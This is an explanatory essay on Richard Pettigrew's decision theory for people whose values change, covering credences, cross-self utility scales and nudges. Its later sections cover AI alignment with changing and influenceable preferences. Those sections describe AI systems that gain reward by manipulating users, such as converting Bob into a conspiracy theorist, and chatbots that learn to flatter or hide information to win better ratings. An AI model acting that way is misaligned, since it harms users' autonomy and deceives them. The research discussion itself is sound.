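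Pettigrew agrees that it would be a mistake simply to adopt the figures for all parents as one's credences. But he thinks it is a mistake because those credences would be unjustified, and that Moss's notion of knowledge is not needed to explain it. If he sees one of two identical twins and knows that he can't tell them apart, he is not even justified in believing that it is Craig and not Charlie. This seems to make matters worse for him, since few would deny that rational choices require justified credences. He replies that a person can use statistics more carefully.

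For example, he enjoys spending time with his nieces and nephew, and he is moderately anxious. Suppose he has good reason to think that only the anxiety affects how much people value parenthood, but he does not know the figures for anxious parents. He might think it equally likely that their figures match those for all parents or that 50% of them value parenthood at −12, 40% at 3 and 10% at 10. He should then average the two sets of figures, which gives him credences of 40%, 50% and 10% and lowers the expected utility from −0.8 to −2.3.

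Moss could reply that these credences are still not knowledge, because he may have missed some other trait that matters. Pettigrew thinks this sets the standard too high. Hardly anyone knows all the causes that affect the chance of rain in the next ten minutes, so by this standard hardly anyone could rely on such a chance when much was at stake. Nor could a doctor rely on trials in which a treatment cured 98% of patients and made 2% much worse. The doctor's case also shows that Moss's problem arises outside new experiences and choices about one's own life, to which Paul thinks her own problem is confined.

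He also doubts that knowledge is an ideal for credences. A justified belief that rain is at least 90% likely seems to him at least as good as knowledge that it is at least 50% likely. But in his version of the case he should take an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 40%, so either belief would lead him to the same choice, which weakens the example. He replies better to the complaint that orthodox decision theory demands too much. If the evidence justifies a range of credences, the orthodox theory lets a person adopt any of them and act on it, so it permits exactly the choices that Moss's view permits under the liberal rule. Moss's view is stricter under the conservative rule, but it may then leave someone with no permitted option.

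Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson (2022) consider the harder problem of planning for experiences that one cannot yet conceive of. Pettigrew can assign credences to −12, 3 and 10 because he knows what he is uncertain about. But he also wants people to include in their descriptions of outcomes everything that any of their possible selves will care about. If parenthood would make him care about something he has no concept of, he cannot put it in the description. He could reserve some credence for possibilities he has not thought of, but he would have little basis for assigning them a utility.

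### Why selves do not share a scale

Even if we knew all of a future self's preferences, we would still have to compare them with those of our other selves, a problem R. A. Briggs raised in 2015. Pettigrew takes utility to be the strength of a desire, which shows in how much people hope for something, what they would risk for it and how disappointed they are when they do not get it. The economist John Harsanyi gave the example of someone who risks their life escaping a despotic government to go to university, which is good evidence that they value education very highly.

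Pettigrew measures these strengths with a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It assigns 0 to a person's worst outcome and 100 to their best. If they are indifferent between a guaranteed job and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the job has a utility of 70. But the choice of 0 and 100 is arbitrary, and the method does not show how one self's numbers relate to another's.

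The scale used for a future self's values can change which career Aneri should choose. Her present self gives police work 3 and conservation 5, while her police self would give them 10 and 1. On these numbers, she should join the police whenever her present self's weight, α, is below 5/7. But halving the police self's numbers to 5 and 0.5 would represent that self's preferences equally well. Police work then scores 3α + 5(1 − α), which is less than conservation's 5 whenever α is above 0, so she should choose conservation.

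The selves' utilities need a common zero as well as a common unit. If the same selves existed whatever Aneri chose, adding 5 to all of one self's utilities would raise both jobs' scores equally. But her police self exists only if she joins the police, so the extra 5 would raise only the score of police work.

Pettigrew argues that we can't put different selves' values on a common scale by setting each self's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. His counterexample is Michael, who keeps imagining more terrible things that could happen. Suppose lemon ice cream is halfway between his worst and best outcomes, at 0.5. He then imagines an outcome as far below his old worst as his best is above it. The new outcome becomes 0, and lemon ice cream rises to 0.75. But Michael does not value ice cream more just because he has thought of something worse. If someone kept imagining better outcomes instead, the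 scale would make everything they already had seem to lose value.

Harsanyi suggested using empathy to compare different people's utilities. If Aneri knows two friends well, she can ask whether she would rather be the first friend in one situation or the second friend in another, and use her answers to put both friends' utilities on one scale. To compare his present and future selves this way, Pettigrew would have to judge whether losing his job now would be worse than being a parent whose child has lost theirs. It isn't obvious that he can make this judgment, and Paul argues that he cannot.

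### Matching intervals

Pettigrew also considers looking for things that both selves value equally, an idea he adapts from Jacob Ross's work on comparing moral theories. Joining the police may change how much Aneri values conformity, but it need not change her taste in ice cream. But a self's utility for eating chocolate ice cream is an average over the lives in which she might eat it. Her police self is certain that she is a police officer and values that life highly, so her utility for eating chocolate ice cream is higher too. At most, the difference in utility between eating chocolate and eating vanilla in otherwise identical lives stays the same, which would give the two selves a common unit but no common zero.

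His own solution, matching intervals, compares a change in utility over time with a difference that a single self sees between two outcomes. For instance, Aneri might judge that her utility for being a police officer who eats chocolate ice cream has risen by exactly as much as she used to prefer chocolate to vanilla in that life. In symbols, if *o*₁ is the life with vanilla, *o*₂ the life with chocolate, U₀ her earlier utility and U₁ her later one, then:

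U₀(o₁) − U₀(o₂) = U₀(o₂) − U₁(o₂)

Once she has chosen a scale for U₀, this equation determines U₁(o₂). A second judgement of this kind, about an outcome her later self values differently from o₂, is enough to determine the zero and the unit of U₁.

The method could produce the numbers in Aneri's example. Suppose her police self gives police work 100 and conservation 0 on her own scale. She judges that her utility for police work has risen by the equivalent of 7 points on her earlier self's scale, and that her utility for conservation has fallen by the equivalent of 4. On the earlier scale, police work is now worth 3 + 7 = 10 and conservation 5 − 4 = 1. Each point on the police self's scale is therefore worth (10 − 1)/100 = 0.09 on the earlier one, and an outcome she puts at 50 is worth 1 + 50 × 0.09 = 5.5.

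Aneri only has to judge whether two differences in strength of desire are equal, not how strong any desire is in absolute terms. But she has to choose a job before her police self exists to make the comparison. She can estimate what that self would judge and treat that judgment as one more uncertainty. If she thinks her utility for police work is equally likely to rise by 7 or by 3, the expected utility of police work for her police self is 8. She should then join the police only if her present self deserves less than 3/5 of the weight.

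An obvious objection is that the method assumes what it should establish, that the two selves' utilities are comparable. The right-hand side of the equation is a difference between these utilities, which is meaningful only if they are already on a common scale. If they are not, no fact could make Aneri's judgement correct.

Pettigrew could reply that he is explaining only how to measure the strength of desires, and that a method of measurement can assume that different selves' desires are comparable. But he would then need another reason to believe they are. A self's willingness to take risks does not provide one, because it reveals only how that self values outcomes relative to one another. Disappointment and hope are more promising. If Aneri remembers how disappointed she used to be when she could not make her own decisions, she may be able to compare that with how she feels now. This assumes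 that equal disappointment indicates equally strong desire in both selves, which is plausible for a person who has changed gradually but less so after a major transformation.

If different selves' desires are not comparable, the theory gives no answer for Aneri, because the 5/7 threshold depends on putting her police self's utility at 10 on her present scale. Pettigrew's argument for averaging also fails, since it relies on distances between different selves' utilities. Fernando's pension choice is less affected. He will have the same retired self whatever he chooses, so he needs only a common unit, and doubling that self's utilities has the same effect as doubling its weight relative to the others. He could still decide how much his retired self's preference should count relative to his present one, though he could not say that any particular weights treated them equally. If all the selves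 he will have either way prefer the same option, that option comes out best on any scale and with any weights.

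## Choices that change someone else's values, including those of AI systems

Aneri and Fernando choose for themselves, but governments and companies can change what other people value and may benefit from the change. In a 2021 post for Open for Debate, Pettigrew said that changing values raise problems for governments that intervene in people's lives and for societies that try to shape humanity's far future. *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves* (Pettigrew 2023) also connects changing values with decisions made on behalf of people with dementia.

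### Nudges that change people's values

A nudge changes how options are presented without removing any of them. For example, a cafeteria can list healthy food first because people tend to favour the first option they see. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges, consider a nudge legitimate if the person would approve of it afterwards if they were fully informed, unbiased and had time to reflect. They mainly want to help people achieve goals they already have.

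L. A. Paul and Sunstein later noticed that this test goes wrong when a nudge changes a person's goals. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, gives the example of a government that nudges him to adopt a child. He now values a child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8. If he adopts, he will value parenthood at 128 and a child-free life at 4, so he will be glad of the nudge, but only because it changed his values. In his 2021 post for Open for Debate, also called *Nudging for Changing Selves*, he points out that by this standard even subliminal messages or emotional blackmail could be legitimate.

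Requiring approval both before and after the nudge would rule this case out, but it would allow a worse one. Suppose he now values parenthood at 128 and a child-free life at 120, and will keep these values if he stays child-free. If he adopts, the values will fall to 12 and 8. He prefers parenthood both before and after, yet the nudge would lead him to a life he would value at 12 instead of one he would value at 120.

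The 2021 post left the problem open. In the 2022 paper, Pettigrew keeps the before-and-after test but applies it to decision-making utilities, which are weighted averages of the values of several selves. If his present self gets three quarters of the weight and his future self one quarter, parenthood in the first case scores 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 128 = 38, against 12 for staying child-free. In the second case, parenthood scores 3/4 × 128 + 1/4 × 12 = 99, against 120 for staying child-free. So the nudge is legitimate in the first case, provided he would still favour it with the weights he uses afterwards, but not in the second.

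The first verdict is surprising because Pettigrew began by saying that such a nudge seemed wrong. With his numbers, the nudge fails the test beforehand only if his present self gets at least about 97% of the weight. A government could override almost any present preference in this way if the new values were strong enough.

Pettigrew's main safeguard is that the weights have to be the person's own. A government would have to infer them from what people say and how they have chosen before. For instance, someone who says they don't recognise themselves in the parent they would become probably gives that future self little weight.

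Many people have never set such weights. Pettigrew thinks a government may nudge them only if it has strong evidence that they would set weights that favour the nudge. Otherwise it would be shaping its citizens' goals, which he compares to party political propaganda in schools. He worries that the government, or any other actor with great power over people's lives, could abuse that power. He doesn't base his objection on autonomy. Some liberals hold that people are autonomous if they endorse their goals on reflection, and the nudged parent would endorse theirs.

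The same respect extends to people's views about rationality. Suppose someone pays £140 a month into a pension and refuses to pay £200 because they care little about their retired self. Pettigrew thinks an official who finds this irrational should not nudge them if they have considered the arguments and still disagree. If the government has good reason to require more saving, it should pass a law.

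A society that shapes the far future affects how many people will exist as well as what they value. Pettigrew notes that requiring the weights to sum to 1, which makes the overall score an average, is a strong and possibly implausible assumption when possible histories contain different numbers of selves. Suppose one future contains a million people who value it at 10, and another contains the same people, who still value it at 10, plus a million more who value it at 8. With equal weights, the first future scores 10 and the second scores 9, so averaging implies that adding people with good lives makes the future worse. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, also considers the far future, but focuses on risk rather than changing values.

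### Why an AI system might change its users

Suppose Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use this example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* to ask which of a person's preferences an AI system should serve when those preferences change. An assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction might soothe her health worries until she was happy to eat badly, an outcome that might have horrified her earlier self.

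Researchers often model an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. The system takes an action, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and a fixed reward function scores the step. The system tries to maximise the total score. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for everything about a person that affects how they evaluate events, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world:

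T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

After action *a*, a world in state *s* and a person in state θ have some probability of changing to *s*′ and θ′. Each θ has its own reward function, so a person may score the same event differently at different times. The designers have to choose which of these scores to add up.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories three times or do nothing, which scores 0. Bob would initially score a showing at −100, but the first one turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further showing at +100. If we score each showing using the values Bob has when it begins, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system does better by changing him. If we use his final values for all three, the total is 300. If we use his original values, the total is −300 and the system should leave him alone.

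Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can change once and cannot change back. If the changed person can be kept more satisfied on average than the unchanged one, a system that adds up moment-by-moment satisfaction will rate the change as worthwhile, provided it plans far enough ahead.

Pettigrew's weighted average reduces this incentive but does not remove it. Suppose Bob's original self has weight α, his conspiracy-theorist self has weight 1 − α, and each scores all three steps. The average is −300α + 300(1 − α), or 300 − 600α, so the system should change Bob if α is below 1/2. If it could make him so fanatical that he scored each step at 1,000, it should change him whenever α was below 10/11. The system can therefore raise its score by making his new values more intense. As with Fernando's retired self, giving the more extreme self less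 weight would prevent this only if the weight fell fast enough as the values intensified.

AI systems may sometimes be justified in changing someone's values. The same numbers could describe someone who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them. Carroll and colleagues recognise that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable, so we cannot distinguish manipulation from education using the model alone.

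### Eight ways to choose whose values count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers might give such a system.

| Objective | Whose values count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's values at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's values at the end | Earlier objections to the change count for nothing |
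| Initial reward | The person's values at the start | The system may lock these values in, or lead the person into a life they come to hate |
| Natural shifts reward | The values the person would have had without the system | The system cannot aim to improve on these values, and may still influence the person |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's values at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | The system may have to do nothing |
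| Myopic reward | The person's values at the next step only | Influence that works immediately still pays, and the system cannot plan ahead |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designers consider correct | The designers have to decide which values are correct |
| ParetoUD | Every set of values the person could come to have | The system may have to do nothing |

Some existing training methods resemble these objectives. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward, because people click according to what they want at that moment. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which is more like final reward. A chatbot may then learn to flatter people or hide information to get a better rating.

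A person's initial values are a safe guide only if they are good enough to keep. Using them protects Bob if he has not yet become a conspiracy theorist. But if he already is one when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he recovers by chance, it will try to convert him back. Similarly, a therapy chatbot might encourage unhealthy patterns of thought because its user endorsed them at the start.

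Relying on a person's initial values does not always prevent influence either. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that counted only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would score every later step at −10.

Planning only one step ahead would stop the system from converting Bob, because the first step brings a loss of 100 and the benefits come later. But it would encourage clickbait, which attracts people immediately and only later makes them lose trust in the recommendations. A system that planned further ahead would avoid clickbait, but would have more opportunities for slow manipulation.

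The most cautious proposal, ParetoUD, permits an action only if every set of values the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues describe this condition as a generalisation of Pettigrew's before-and-after test, but note that he applies his test to averaged utilities. In his adoption examples, ParetoUD forbids the nudge that takes him from 12 to 128, because his present self prefers to stay child-free, and permits the nudge that takes him from 120 to 12, because he prefers parenthood both before and after. Because of the averaging, Pettigrew's rule gives the opposite verdict in both cases. It handles the second case better, since a system can respect every preference between two lives and still leave someone with a life they hardly value.

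Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's theory makes significant progress, though they report that Paul was not convinced. They have two doubts. First, a person who reconsiders the weights at every decision could end up with inconsistent plans, even if the weights are reasonable. Second, they question whether weights and utilities can be separated, because Bob's present utilities may already include how much he cares about being a happy conspiracy theorist later. This is close to Sarah Moss's objection, which Pettigrew's distinction between local and decision-making utility is meant to answer. The first doubt is more serious for an AI system that has to carry out a long plan.

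*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which Carroll also co-wrote, objects that adding up the values of a person's selves ignores the practical unity that makes them one person. This objection matters more when someone else does the adding up. A person who weighs their own selves is still leading one life and can change the weights, but an AI system that applies weights on their behalf may treat the selves as separate people with competing interests.

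### Later work on changing users

Before designers can weigh a person's earlier and later values, they need to know whether the values have really changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 comparisons each, and repeated six of the comparisons in every session to test consistency. On average, people changed their answer to the same question 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard.

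Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over time, while others changed their answers more randomly. Keswani and colleagues think an AI system should follow a change that comes from reflection but not one that comes from tiredness. Pettigrew's theory needs the same distinction, because an answer someone gives when tired is poor evidence of what a self values. But the choices alone do not show why someone changed their mind. The sessions also covered two weeks at most, so the results provide little evidence about slow changes like Fernando's.

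*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies Paul's and Pettigrew's ideas to AI assistants. An assistant that learns only from past preferences gives all the weight to past selves and none to future ones. In the paper's model, stronger anchoring to past preferences lowers the population's utility, although faster updating may offset some of the loss. Faster updating is a good remedy if people change by themselves, but it brings back the problem with real-time reward if the assistant causes the change.

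Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, consider ParetoUD too cautious because it would often recommend doing nothing. They would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, within limits on how it may change that person. One limit is on conflict among the person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values. Another is that the person's final self, looking back, must not be too dissatisfied with what happened compared with readily available alternatives.

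The second limit has the same flaw as Thaler and Sunstein's test, since a system could satisfy it by changing the final self. The proposal therefore depends on its other limits, including those on how far a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs. These seem more promising than a single formula for whose values count, because they restrict manipulation without ruling out all influence. But someone still has to decide how much change is too much, which is as hard as setting Pettigrew's weights.

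The incentive also exists for whole populations. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) points out that less diverse preferences may be easier to satisfy, so an AI system that serves many people could gain by making their preferences more alike. This would not necessarily be a loss according to a weighted average of everyone's future values, even if most people today would consider it one.

### When an AI system's own values change

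An AI system's own values may also change when developers retrain it. Carroll and colleagues discuss retraining only as a way to keep up with users, and warn that it may not prevent lock-in, because users the system has already influenced may ask for more of the same. They do not ask whether the system's earlier or later values should govern its choices. Pettigrew's argument from fairness would not easily apply to that question. It assumes that none of the selves is mistaken about what is valuable, but developers may retrain a system because they think its earlier values were wrong.
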